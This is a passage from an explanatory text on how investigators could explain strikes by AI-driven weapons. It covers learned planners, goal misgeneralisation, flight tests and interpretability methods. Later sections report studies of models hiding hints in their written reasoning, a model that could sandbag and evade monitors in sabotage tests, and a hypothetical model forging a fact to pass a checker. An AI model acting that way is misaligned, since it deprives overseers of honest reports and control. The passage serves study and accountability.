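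This version of MuZero predicted a single result for each action. Schrittwieser and colleagues left actions with uncertain results for later work and did not address games with hidden information, such as poker. A second look at a truck has two possible results, and the truck's identity is hidden, so we can infer little from superhuman chess play about how well such a planner would handle the truck.

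### From pictures and instructions to movement

Vision-language-action models are a newer type of learned planner, mostly for robots that handle objects. The model receives camera images and an instruction in ordinary words, such as "put the cup on the shelf", and produces numbers that set the robot's next small movements. It repeats this several times a second with new images. Developers usually start with a network trained on images and text from the internet, so it already connects the word "cup" with pictures of cups. They then train it on recordings of people operating robots.

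A learned planner relies mostly on large-scale imitation learning and reproduces a trained response. Some versions write out a short plan in words before moving. Unless other software compares several such plans, the text is another trained output, which may or may not have influenced the movement.

If the invented aircraft used a model like this, it would have no clear boundary between the classifier and the planner, so the investigator could no longer ask separately why the software labelled the truck a radar vehicle and why it then chose to strike. The model would take in images and an order and output a steering command, and there might be no score of 0.91 to examine. The wording of the order would also become evidence, because "destroy the radar vehicle" and "destroy any radar vehicle you find" might produce different movements.

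### Why the parameters contain no readable rule

A neural network consists of many simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numerical weights, adds up the results and a constant, and passes the total through a fixed function. *Neuro-Symbolic AI for Military Applications* (Hagos and Rawat, 2024) describes knowledge in such a network as distributed across its connections and weights. Each of Pope's three fighting policies had a single layer of 12,288 hidden units, so the network multiplied each input, such as the opponent's distance, by 12,288 separate weights before combining it with the other inputs.

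In the symbolic version of the invented aircraft, an engineer can search the file for 0.85 and find the threshold. The learned version behaves as though it had a second threshold at 0.905, but a search of its weights for 0.905 would find nothing, or only a coincidental match. The behavior comes from thousands of weights that also affect how the aircraft responds to fuel, height and distance. Changing one of them would shift many decisions slightly, and deleting one would probably make no visible difference.

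Engineers can find such a threshold from outside the network by feeding in scores from 0.85 to 1 and noting where the choice changes. But the result holds only for the fuel, height and distance they used, and testing ten other inputs at ten settings each would mean trying ten billion combinations. Researchers can also look inside a network and recover some of what it has learned.

People can read the reward and the training code, but the planner doesn't follow either as a rule in flight. If every civilian truck in the simulator happened to score below 0.85, the planner would never have struck one in training. The manufacturer could then show a court a penalty of 100 for striking civilian trucks, even though that penalty had no effect on the planner's parameters.

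### When training produces the wrong goal

A planner can learn a goal that its designers never intended, even when the reward is correct. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) shows this with CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character runs past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the player received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else, and the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the coin was later put in random places, the trained player still dodged the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

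In the training levels, going for the coin and going right earned the same reward, so the reward could not distinguish them. Langosco and colleagues call the result goal misgeneralisation, in which a system stays competent in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. They distinguish this from a loss of ability, such as getting stuck. An aircraft that flies skilfully to the wrong vehicle will hit it, while one that loses its way over unfamiliar ground may do no harm.

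The researchers found similar behaviour in other games. A player that had learned to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89 per cent of the time, following colour rather than shape. Another player was trained in mazes with few keys and rewarded only for opening chests. In mazes with plenty of keys, it went out of its way to collect more than it could use.

Putting the coin in a random place in just 2 per cent of training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the CoinRun experiment with the same outcome, and also found that spreading the coins over the last fifth of each level was enough to make the player collect them anywhere. A weapon's designers have to guess which feature to vary, whereas the CoinRun researchers knew because they had set up the problem deliberately.

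How often a player gets the coin does not by itself show whether it was after the coin. In *CoinRun* (2023), a player trained in the usual way got the coin in 59.13 per cent of the changed levels, but a baseline player got it in 55.50 per cent. The researchers thought the small difference could come from better avoidance of monsters and lava. The same caution applies to a weapon that hits the right target in most trials.

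Langosco and colleagues also compared the actor with the critic. Although the designers had rewarded the coin, the critic gave its highest values to positions at the end wall, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. The researchers then made the wall passable. If the actor had learned to seek the positions the critic rated highest, it should have stayed at the wall, but it continued to the right all 114 times it got there. This experiment is a good reason to doubt that a critic's values would faithfully explain an aircraft's action if a developer offered them as the reason after a strike.

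If every radar vehicle in the invented aircraft's simulator was parked and nearly every civilian truck was moving, the planner could have learned to strike parked vehicles. The telephone truck may have stopped for repairs to its mast. The penalty for hitting a civilian truck would still be correct, and the planner would still choose correctly in nearly all tests in the same simulator.

An investigator can distinguish this fault from a badly chosen reward by recreating many encounters like the one with the truck and adding up the reward the planner earns. If the planner keeps striking, a high total means the designers rewarded the wrong thing, while a low total means either that training produced the wrong goal or that the planner was never competent in such situations. One encounter isn't enough, because even a planner that chooses perfectly will sometimes strike the wrong object when there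 is a 91 per cent chance that the object is a radar vehicle.

All of this evidence comes from small games, and nobody has published a figure for how often goal misgeneralisation occurs in military systems. It mainly requires that something easier to learn coincides with the reward in training, which could easily happen in a simulator built by a few engineers on a deadline.

### Learned control in military aircraft

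Public evidence about learned planners in full-sized military aircraft comes mainly from tests of the X-62A (a modified American F-16) and the Swedish Gripen E. For each test, it matters whether the software had learned to choose manoeuvres, recognise targets, or both.

The X-62A first flew under the control of AI programs in December 2022. The Air Force Research Laboratory counts 12 test flights between 1 and 16 December. According to *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), programs from four developers flew the aircraft in DARPA's part of the tests, using simulated weapons against simulated adversaries. The programme manager reported no major problems but some differences from the results in simulation.

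In 2023 the aircraft fought practice dogfights against human-piloted F-16s, coming within 2,000 feet of them. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, writes that safety pilots on board could disengage the AI but never had to during the dogfights. Kohler gives no score, and Breaking Defense quotes the programme manager as saying that asking who won misses the nuance of the testing. Copp (2024), in *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride*, describes a May 2024 flight in which the aircraft carried Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall at more than 550 miles an hour.

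These DARPA flights tested learned planning without learned perception. Search explains that the programs worked the stick, rudder and throttle but received data about the other aircraft directly, so they did not have to find it with sensors. The data came to fewer than 100 numbers, whereas real sensors might deliver megabits every second. The programs never had to tell a fighter from an airliner, so the flights provide no evidence about mistakes like the one with the truck.

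Not every autonomy test on the X-62A involves a learned planner. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes a September 2024 test in which a human pilot flew the aircraft while a safety layer enforced flight limits.

The Gripen tests of 2025 went further, because the target data came from the aircraft's own sensors. Between 28 May and 3 June, Centaur, a program from the German company Helsing, flew the Gripen E in practice combat beyond visual range. Taylor (2025), in *AI agent completes air combat test flight on Gripen E fighter*, reports that Centaur uses reinforcement learning with self-play, in which a program trains against copies of itself. Its planner is therefore learned, but the companies' public statements do not show whether the software that turned sensor readings into targets was learned too.

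Accounts of these flights disagree about what the human did, which would be a central question after a real attack. Taylor writes that Centaur "issued fire commands". Saab (2025), which makes the Gripen, stated that it "cued the pilot to fire", and TWZ's *Saab’s Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements* agrees, adding that the weapons were simulated. Shephard Media's *Saab and Helsing hail world-first as Gripen E aircraft flies with ‘Centaur’* differs even on who was flying, reporting that a pilot followed the program's commands and that the first two flights took place in a simulator. Saab's account is the most direct, but even though these tests were publicised and the companies were cooperative, outsiders cannot be certain from press coverage what the human did.

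The distinction may not last, because Helsing plans to put Centaur in an uncrewed combat aircraft, which will have no pilot on board to take a cue. Taylor (2025), in *Autonomous fighter jet design CA-1 Europa unveiled by Helsing*, reports this plan and says the company expects the aircraft to be operational within four years.

In April 2026 the X-62A also began to use live sensor data. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) describes 27 intercepts in eight flights, in which an infrared pod tracked a T-38 jet and passed the data to an AI agent that steered the X-62A into position. Neither Lockheed Martin nor Kohler's account for the Air Force, *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, explains how the developers trained the agent. Because the pod did the tracking, these flights don't prove that a learned system can identify targets.

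Saab has since flown its own agents on the Gripen E, again beyond visual range. It announced them on 3 November 2026 and says they trained on millions of simulated flight hours, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Saab протестировала собственные ИИ-агенты в управлении истребителем Gripen E*. Airforce Technology's *Saab tests in-house AI agent in Gripen E beyond-visual-range trials* adds that the agents use simulated results to refine their decisions against defined objectives. This sounds like reinforcement learning, though the company's description would also fit other methods. Shephard Media's *Saab's flight-tested AI agents signal new era of crewed-uncrewed fighter systems* reports that Saab expects operational testing or use within months.

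A learned planner's performance can depend heavily on the machine around it. In *BVR Sim* (2026), a policy trained only on a simulated F-16 won 52.81 per cent of its fights in that aircraft, 22.00 per cent in an F/A-18 and 80.11 per cent in an F-22. Its orders went through a lower-level controller with settings for each aircraft. When the researchers used the F-16 settings in the other two aircraft, the policy's win rate fell to 1.88 per cent in the F/A-18 and zero in the F-22. The policy's parameters were identical throughout, so an investigator who preserved only those would miss the cause of the drop.

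The other project, *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (2026), tested a small interceptor drone with a learned controller. Early flights went badly, and the researchers could not tell whether the controller was at fault or the camera was losing the target. They replaced the real target with a virtual one whose position the software supplied directly, and the drone intercepted it. This made the controller much less likely to be at fault. They also found that the controller had received data 10 to 20 times a second in earlier flights, although it had been trained on data arriving 40 to 50 times a second.

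## Testing explanations of a learned planner's decision

After a strike, an investigator can test a learned planner much as the drone team tested its controller. She can replay the same inputs with one changed and see whether the planner still chooses to strike. She can use the same tests to check any explanation she receives, whether from the manufacturer, analysis software or the planner itself.

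### Replaying the strike

She first runs the logged inputs, unchanged, through the software version that flew. In the invented case, the classifier should give the truck a score of 0.91, and the planner should assign a value of 0.82 to striking and 0.8145 to looking again. If all three numbers match the log, she almost certainly has the right software and inputs. A match in the final choice alone is weaker evidence, because the planner has only three actions and a different version could easily pick the same one.

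If the engineers left the planner's randomness on in flight, a single replay proves very little. With the settings that gave nearly even odds of striking or looking again, no feature of the truck explains a single choice, so the investigator would have to replay the encounter perhaps 1,000 times and report how often the planner struck.

Some planners also keep a memory of what they have observed. If the aircraft had passed a real radar vehicle on the same road ten minutes earlier, that sighting might have affected its choice, but a replay of the last few seconds would leave the sighting out. The investigator would have to replay the whole flight or load the planner's recorded memory.

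A successful replay shows that this software produces a decision to strike when given these inputs. It doesn't show whether the sensors recorded the scene accurately, or which parts of the input affected the decision.

### Changing one factor at a time

To find out what mattered, the investigator changes one feature of the input, leaves the rest alone and runs the software again. A different choice in one encounter may mean little, because the values of striking and looking again were only 0.0055 apart and almost anything could have tipped the balance. So she makes the same change in 200 simulated encounters in which the planner immediately struck a parked truck with a mast, and counts how often its choice changes. The results might look like this:

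| Change | Truck's score | Choice for the truck | Changed choices in 200 other encounters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.91 | Strike | 0 |
| Remove the mast | 0.34 | Look again | 171 |
| Set the truck moving | 0.91 | Look again | 148 |
| Repaint the truck | 0.90 | Look again | 9 |
| Double the remaining fuel | 0.91 | Strike | 4 |

An expert for the manufacturer could truthfully testify that the aircraft would have looked again if the truck had been another colour. But repainting changed the choice in under 5 per cent of the other encounters, so colour generally has little effect on the system's behaviour. The mast and the lack of movement matter far more, and testing them implicates different components. Removing the mast lowers the score, so the classifier responds to masts. Making the truck move changes the choice but leaves the score at 0.91, which suggests that the planner learned to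 prefer parked targets.

An investigator who changes one factor at a time can miss causes when either one alone would be enough to produce the decision. Suppose the classifier gave a high score to any vehicle with a mast or a generator, and the truck had both. Removing either one would leave the score high, so she would wrongly rule out both. She can also remove factors in pairs, but with ten factors there are 45 pairs to test.

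It is also hard to change only one thing in a picture. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, faced this problem with programs that play Atari video games. Covering part of the screen with a grey patch produces an image that could never occur in the game, and a network's response to it may be meaningless. They therefore used versions of the games in which they could move the objects themselves and let the game redraw the screen. Even then, a change can be "fat-hand", their term for one that accidentally alters something else that matters. If the investigator removes the truck's mast and the mast's shadow disappears too, she won't know which of the two the classifier responded to.

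To test a weapon's planner, she would need a simulator with realistic images, or a similar truck on a test range. She would also need the simulator to show what happens after a changed choice, because once the planner decides to look again, the aircraft turns and the recorded video no longer shows what its camera would have seen. Atrey and colleagues expect their method to work badly for repeated changes to planners with a memory, because these can memorise.

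An explanation should also hold in cases other than those used to devise it. Suppose the manufacturer claims that the classifier had learned the shape of a radar antenna, and that this mast happened to look like one. If so, trucks carrying ladders or cranes should score low. The investigator writes this prediction down before testing 100 such trucks. If 60 of them score above 0.85, the claim is wrong. If none do, the claim passes the test, but the classifier might still make this mistake with 3 per cent of such trucks, since it would then have about a 5 per cent chance (0.97¹⁰⁰) of making no mistakes in 100 trials.

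### The smallest change that alters the choice

The investigator can have software search for a counterfactual input, the input closest to the logged one that leads to a different choice, instead of choosing the changes herself. The invented planner looks again when the score is below about 0.905, so a drop from 0.91 to 0.90 would have been enough to make it look again. A court can see from this how close the decision was, but not why the score was 0.91.

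The smallest change to an image that alters a classifier's decision is often invisible to people, like the one that made a classifier label a lion as a library. Such a change would show that the classifier is fragile, but a judge who wants to know about masts would learn nothing from it. Atrey and colleagues mention a 2019 project that used a second neural network to generate altered game scenes in which a program acts differently. These scenes may look more natural, but the second network could introduce unintended changes of its own.

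A party to a dispute can pick whichever counterfactual suits it, as it can with explanations of a symbolic plan. "The aircraft would have looked again if the driver had kept moving" is true in the invented case, but it makes the strike sound like the driver's fault. The investigator should also ask which changes within the manufacturer's control would have made the aircraft look again.

### Saliency maps

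Testing every object in an image takes time, so an investigator may use a saliency map to choose where to start. The map highlights the parts of the image that appear to matter most to a network's output. The simplest type shows the gradient ∂S/∂x, which measures how much the score S would change if pixel x changed slightly. Other types are made by blurring or covering one patch at a time and recording the effect.

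Saliency maps can look convincing even when they have nothing to do with what the network learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's parameters with random numbers, layer by layer. A map that depends on what the network learned should then change a great deal. Maps from the plain gradient and GradCAM changed this much, but those from Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM did not, even when every parameter was random. Two other methods gave mixed results. Their maps for a picture of a small bird still showed the bird's outline after several groups of layers had been randomized, but a numerical comparison that accounted for plus and minus signs found almost no similarity to the original maps.

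In another test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images. The network memorised more than 95 per cent of the false labels but did no better than chance on new images. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, even though the network had not learned to recognise digits. The researchers also ran an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without a neural network, and its output closely resembled some of the saliency maps.

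*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that whether a method passes the random-parameter test depends on the images. Both the plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation passed on specially designed tasks, such as labelling pictures that contain several objects when only one determines the label. The paper also points out that the correct map is generally unknown. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applied both of the 2018 tests to software that locates objects as well as labelling them, which is closer to what a weapon needs. Researchers still use the random-parameter test on new methods, as in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025). But a map that passes can still mislead, because passing shows only that the map depends on the network's parameters.

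Atrey and colleagues reviewed 11 papers about game-playing programs and found 46 claims that relied on saliency maps. Only three came with further experimental evidence. The researchers then tested some claims themselves. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, and maps often highlight a gap in the wall, which suggests that the program has learned to aim for gaps. When the researchers moved the gap sideways, the highlighting didn't reliably follow it.

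In Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, the maps highlighted the score displayed on the screen. The researchers altered the displayed score in four ways. The program then earned fewer points, usually because it died early, but the highlighting hardly changed. The displayed score mattered to the program's play, which is surprising because a person would treat it as decoration. The maps correctly highlighted it but showed almost nothing about how it affected play.

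If a map of the invented truck highlighted the mast, the investigator would have good reason to test the mast first. But she couldn't yet say that the mast raised the score, because many maps show only the size of an effect and would also highlight a feature that lowered the score.

### Readable copies of a policy

If a planner takes in a short list of numbers instead of an image, engineers can train a decision tree to copy it. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the score is above 0.905, that ends in an action. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) presented a method for this called VIPER. It records which action the planner would take in a range of situations and trains a tree on these examples. The tree then chooses the actions, which leads to new situations, and VIPER adds the planner's choices in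 those situations to the examples. It gives more weight to situations in which the worst action would turn out much worse than the best one. After several rounds, it keeps the best tree.

VIPER produced trees with fewer than 1,000 nodes that performed perfectly on the Atari game Pong, on a simplified version of it, and on the task of balancing a pole on a cart. Because software can check a tree much more easily than a network, Bastani and colleagues could try to prove that their tree would never lose the simplified game. They found a case in which it would lose, and fixed the problem by making the paddle slightly longer.

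But such a proof covers only the tree. If the aircraft flew with the original network, the investigator has to know whether the tree and the network choose the same actions, and equal rewards don't show that they do. In the encounter with the truck, a tree that looked again would earn only 0.0055 less than the network on average, even though it disagreed with the network about whether to strike. She should run the tree on the logged inputs and on many similar encounters, and count how often it picks the network's action.

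Another common objection is that the trees are too large. According to *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), one can always list the rules that led a VIPER tree to an action, but people can't work through a deep tree themselves. Size matters less when explaining a single strike afterward, because a tree with 999 nodes and 500 possible endings involves only about nine questions per decision if it is evenly balanced. A commander who wanted to know beforehand what the aircraft might do would have to consider all 500 endings.

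The tree's questions may also be misleading. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) finds that VIPER's trees don't achieve the best balance between size and performance, so a reader could attach importance to a question that a better tree wouldn't contain. Bastani and colleagues also gave their Pong tree the positions of objects instead of the screen image. A similar tree might copy the invented planner, but it couldn't explain how the classifier turned a picture of a telephone truck into a score of 0.91.

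### Probing the network's internal activity

Researchers can also examine the numbers inside a network while it runs. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts something from those numbers, such as whether the robot is about to turn left. If the probe succeeds, those numbers contain that information.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) used probes to test whether a network that plays Sokoban plans ahead. In this puzzle, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets, and one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The network had learned by trial and error and was not given a search program or a separate model of the game.

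The researchers guessed that a network that planned would represent, for each square of the board, the direction in which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. The network keeps 32 numbers per square in each of its three layers. Probes trained on these numbers predicted the future moves far better than probes that received only the board. Together, the predictions for all the squares formed routes from boxes to targets. In some puzzles, the network appeared to start with an obvious route that was blocked and then replace it with a longer one. The plans improved when the researchers made the player stand still for five steps before its first move.

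A probe can find information that a network contains but doesn't use, so Bush and colleagues also tested whether changing the network's internal activity changed its behaviour. They designed puzzles with a short and a long solution, and altered the activity to represent the long one. For the player's route, this made the player take the long path in 90 to 99 per cent of cases, depending on the layer. For a box's route, it worked in 56 to 81 per cent. Random changes of similar size worked in 28 to 34 per cent of cases for the player and 4 to 32 per cent for the box, with large differences between attempts. This is good evidence that the network acted on the plans that the probes had found.

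An investigator therefore shouldn't assume that a planner without a written search program merely reacts. For the invented aircraft, a probe might show that the network had represented a second look and then dropped it. She would need full access to the network, thousands of recorded encounters to train the probe, and a good guess about what to look for. The guess was fairly easy in Sokoban, which has an 8-by-8 board, no hidden information and no randomness. Bush and colleagues found similar evidence in a small Pac-Man game and in another type of network, but they leave open whether this kind of planning occurs more generally.

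A probe's label can be wrong too. If nearly every parked vehicle with a mast in the training data was a radar vehicle, a probe for "radar vehicle" would succeed even if the network represented only parked vehicles with masts. To tell which of these the network represents, the investigator would need examples of parked vehicles with masts that are not radar vehicles, such as the telephone truck.

### Reasons stated in words

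Suppose the invented aircraft had a planner that writes out a short plan before moving, and its log contained the sentence "The vehicle carries a radar antenna, so I will strike." A model trained on human writing can produce an equally fluent explanation whether its choice depended on an antenna, a shadow or the fact that the truck was parked, so the sentence's fluency is not evidence of what caused the choice.

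Most of the experiments on this problem use language models that answer exam questions. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic added six types of hint to multiple-choice questions, including an expert's opinion and an answer key hidden in the question's data. They looked at cases in which a hint had changed the model's answer. Young (2026) reports their results in *Lie to Me*. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39 per cent of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it. When further training made models exploit hints more often, their reasoning mentioned this less than 2 per cent of the time.

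Young repeated the experiment with 12 models that anyone can download, and got 10,276 cases in which a hint changed the answer. Depending on the model, the hint was acknowledged in 39.7 to 89.9 per cent of these cases. Models were especially likely to leave out the hint when it was a claim that they had given the same answer in an earlier conversation. They acknowledged the hint more often when it came from unauthorised access to the answer key.

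These percentages depend heavily on how the researcher measures them. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent in Young's study, almost twice its earlier result, probably in part because his hints were more explicit and his definition of acknowledgement was broader. Even on the same text, one automated judge counted 69.7 per cent of all cases as faithful and another procedure counted 82.6 per cent. For the model Qwen3.5-27B, the figures were 68.3 and 98.9 per cent. An expert who tells a court that a model is "90 per cent faithful" should have to explain who judged it and on what questions.

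An aircraft's working notes may reveal more to an investigator than the one-line reason it sends its operator. By a rough count of keywords, the hint appeared in about 87.5 per cent of the models' working notes but only 28.6 per cent of their final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, it appeared in 93 per cent of the notes and none of the answers.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, think that tests with hints are too harsh. A short text can't include everything that influenced a network, so leaving out a hint may make the reasoning incomplete without making it false. In one test, they replaced the reasoning with three dots. In many settings this changed the answer in more than 20 per cent of the cases counted as unfaithful in the hint test, so the text had affected the answer even though it didn't mention the hint. When they had models answer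 the same question 16 times, one small model mentioned a hint from a professor at least once in close to 90 per cent of cases, while the other two models stayed below 50 per cent. Extra attempts hardly increased mentions of hints hidden in the question's data or conveyed by marks on the answers.

Their distinction is reasonable, but an incomplete reason can mislead an investigator just as badly. If the aircraft's text mentions an antenna but not that the truck was parked, she may never test whether being parked affected the decision. She can still use both of their techniques. She can generate the reasoning many times from the logged inputs and add every factor that comes up to her list of things to test. If the planner takes its own text as input before acting, she can replace the text with dots. If the aircraft still strikes, the decision didn't depend on the stated reason.

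Newer models may also reveal less in their reasoning than older ones. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose language model released in September, reports that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that an overseer is less able to detect bad behaviour from what it writes. The Stack quotes the model's documentation as describing a "substantial decrease". OpenAI found that Astra has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly in tests without being detected, and it sometimes got past the company's monitors during sabotage tasks.

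OpenAI stresses that these results come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol overall. It found no evidence that Astra hides messages in ordinary-looking text. Fortune (2026) reports that some outside experts worry more about future models, because they fear Astra's design, which uses looped Transformers, will encourage other companies to build models whose reasoning people can't read at all.

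These findings mean that a manufacturer can't rely on a study of an earlier version of its planner. If the planner's written reasons are part of the evidence, someone has to test the version used in the attack. Astra is not a weapon's planner, though, and the findings don't show that a targeting model would conceal its reasons.

### What an expert witness could establish

An expert could use replay to establish what the system did, such as that the classifier gave the truck a score of 0.91 and that the planner chose to strike without a second look. If the log is intact and the replay matches every number in it, this finding is close to certain, and it doesn't depend on any theory about how the network works. The other side would have to challenge the records, perhaps by showing that an update had changed the software or that part of the log was missing.

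The expert could also testify about which inputs changed the planner's choice. In the invented case, removing the mast changed it in 171 of 200 similar encounters, or 85.5 per cent. If those encounters are a fair sample, the true figure is probably between 80 and 90 per cent. The other side's expert can repeat the experiment, which makes the finding fairly secure for the conditions tested. It is less secure if the edited images look unnatural, or if the encounters differ from the real one in fuel, height or light. A saliency map, a decision tree or a written reason can suggest what to test, but the expert shouldn't present any of them as a finding of cause without testing it.

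Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, argues that explanations mainly help designers and people who troubleshoot unwanted behaviour, while soldiers who deploy a weapon need to predict when it will fail. A finding such as "it mistakes telephone masts for radars" may help both groups, because an engineer then knows what to fix and a commander knows which areas to avoid. Wood also warns that describing a weapon as explainable may make it seem less likely to make mistakes, which may lead people to trust it too much.

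It is much harder to establish why training made the classifier respond to masts. Suppose the expert counts the training images and finds no civilian trucks with masts. Their absence is a plausible cause, but the network might have made the mistake for another reason, such as poor image resolution. The best test is to add the missing images, train again and see whether the problem disappears. A similar problem largely disappeared in CoinRun when the researchers moved the coin in a few levels.

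Retraining the network with the missing images added requires the original data, the training code and possibly a lot of computing. Training also usually starts from random numbers, so two runs on identical data can produce networks with different weaknesses. The expert should therefore train several networks on the original images and several on the expanded set. If nine of ten trained on the original images responded to masts, and only one of ten trained on the expanded set did, she would have strong evidence that the missing images tend to cause the error. She still couldn't be certain that they caused it in the weapon's network. She would also have to learn from the people who assembled the data why the images were missing.

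## Systems that combine rules and learning

Many robots use written rules for some steps and learned parameters for others. Engineers call such systems neuro-symbolic, and Hagos and Rawat point out that there are many ways to build one. After a strike, an investigator has to find out where the learned parameters entered the decision and which component could have stopped the strike. She can then rerun the written rules and experiment on the learned components.

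### A learned classifier with a symbolic planner

When the invented aircraft's planner is symbolic, a classifier gives the planner a list of facts. The investigator can retrace the planner's search from that list and separately test the classifier that produced it. If the aircraft logged only its images and its final action, she would have to recreate the list by running the classifier again, and she could not check the result against the list used in flight.

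The software must also track which facts belong to which object. Suppose the truck drives behind a barn and a different vehicle comes out. If the software treats them as one object, "seen twice" becomes true although the aircraft has seen each vehicle only once. If the truck itself comes out and the software treats it as new, the planner loses the facts already recorded about it. The rules for matching objects may be in neither the classifier nor the planner, so an investigator who examines only those two could miss the fault.

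### A learned planner with rules that check it

Engineers can let a learned planner propose an action and use written rules to permit or block it. An early design for weapons is the ethical governor, created by the American roboticist Ronald Arkin and named after the device that limits a steam engine's speed. It sits between the weapon and the software that proposes an attack. It permits lethal force only if no rule prohibits the attack and at least one rule, such as one in the mission's orders, requires it.

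In 2018 Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues described a related method, shielding, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*. Engineers write a safety rule in formal logic and a simplified model of what can happen after each action, and software builds a shield from the two. The software looks for the largest set W of situations that obey the rule and have at least one action certain to lead to a situation in W. The shield permits an action only if every situation it could lead to is in W. It can remove the other actions before the planner chooses, or replace a forbidden choice afterwards.

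Suppose the rule is that the invented aircraft must never run out of fuel in the air. It is 10 minutes from base with 12 minutes of fuel, and a second look takes 3 minutes. A second look would leave 9 minutes of fuel for a 10-minute flight, so the shield blocks it, even though the aircraft would still have fuel when the look ended.

The shield's fuel rule can cause an attack. With a penalty of 2 for hitting the wrong object, the learned planner assigned a value of 0.8145 to looking again and 0.73 to striking. Once the shield blocks a second look, the planner takes the best remaining action, which is to strike. The investigator can discover this only if the log records how the planner ranked the actions before the shield intervened. Without that record, training would appear to have made the planner too aggressive, and the manufacturer might retrain a planner that had ranked the actions sensibly.

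If engineers leave a shield on during training, the planner may never make a forbidden strike and so never learn how bad the consequences are. Removing the rule against such strikes in a later update could then be dangerous, even if the planner's parameters stay the same.

### A language model with a symbolic checker

A language model can propose a plan, and a program such as VAL can check it against the planner's files. If the plan breaks a rule, the program rejects it and can send back the reason so that the model can try again. The investigator can confirm that the program was right to accept a plan even if nobody can explain why the model proposed it.

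Two Australian studies of advice for the public sector, summarised in *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026), give some evidence that outside rules can change a language model's behaviour. In one, Kereopa-Yorke and Praino put a layer of fixed rules between users and four leading models. The rules controlled which sources a model could rely on, required citations, and declined high-risk questions or passed them to a person. Every model improved across about 12,600 scored responses. In the other study, a simpler layer reduced the gap between the highest and lowest refusal rates of ten models from 95.9 to 21.9 percentage points, but language models had drafted and audited the questions. Kereopa-Yorke and Praino limit their recommendations to single answers, excluding systems that act, and a weapon that keeps revising its plan is a much harder case.

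Repeated attempts are a problem for any checker that sometimes makes mistakes. Suppose it misses 2 per cent of unlawful plans. If the model submits 20 different unlawful plans and the checker's errors are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33 per cent. An investigator who receives only the accepted plan can't tell how many plans the checker rejected before it.

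The rejected plans may also show how the model responded to each rejection. Suppose the checker rejects a strike because the fact "search for people completed" is missing. A model that can edit the list of facts might add it, and the plan would pass the next check even though no one had searched. The facts therefore have to come from a component that the model can't change.

### A symbolic planner with learned estimates

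A symbolic planner can use a neural network to estimate the remaining cost, instead of a hand-designed heuristic. Suppose engineers assign a cost of 1 to a second look, 5 to a strike without a second look, and 1 to a strike after one. The lowest-cost plan is [look again, strike], which costs 2. But the network estimates a remaining cost of 6 after a second look, perhaps because second looks in its training missions often led to long searches. A* compares f = 1 + 6 = 7 for looking again with f = 5 + 0 = 5 for striking at once, and returns the immediate strike.

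The investigator can test this by setting every estimate to zero and running A* again. A* then returns the lowest-cost plan in the file, which includes the second look, so the network's estimate caused the immediate strike. If the plan had stayed the same, she would have had to question the written costs instead. The test may be impossible on a large problem, because the search might not finish without estimates.

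A network can also supply the probabilities in a planner that compares average outcomes. If destroying a radar vehicle scores 10 points, hitting a civilian truck scores −100 and taking a second look scores −1, the planner should strike immediately only when the chance of error is below 1 per cent. But if the network gives a telephone truck a 99.5 per cent chance of being a radar vehicle, striking averages 0.995 × 10 − 0.005 × 100 = 9.45 points, against 9.95 − 1 = 8.95 for looking again. The planner therefore strikes the truck, despite a penalty that would look cautious to anyone reading the file.

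### Rules that supply a justification

Some researchers want the checking layer to give legal reasons as well as block actions. In *Reasonable Machines*, Benzmüller and Lomfeld (2020) propose surrounding a learned system with "ethico-legal governors". These search for a justification of each decision under laws and ethical rules that regulators have put into formal logic. Benzmüller and Lomfeld consider this more promising than explaining the learned system's inner workings, though they would use both.

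Many psychologists think people act on intuition and find reasons afterwards. Benzmüller and Lomfeld argue that society can ignore a person's original motive if the action and the reasons meet its standards. They conclude that a machine doesn't need to be transparent either, as long as it can produce such reasons after the decision. They would even accept reasons from a second neural network whose own workings are hidden. Their paper is a research manifesto and reports no experiments.

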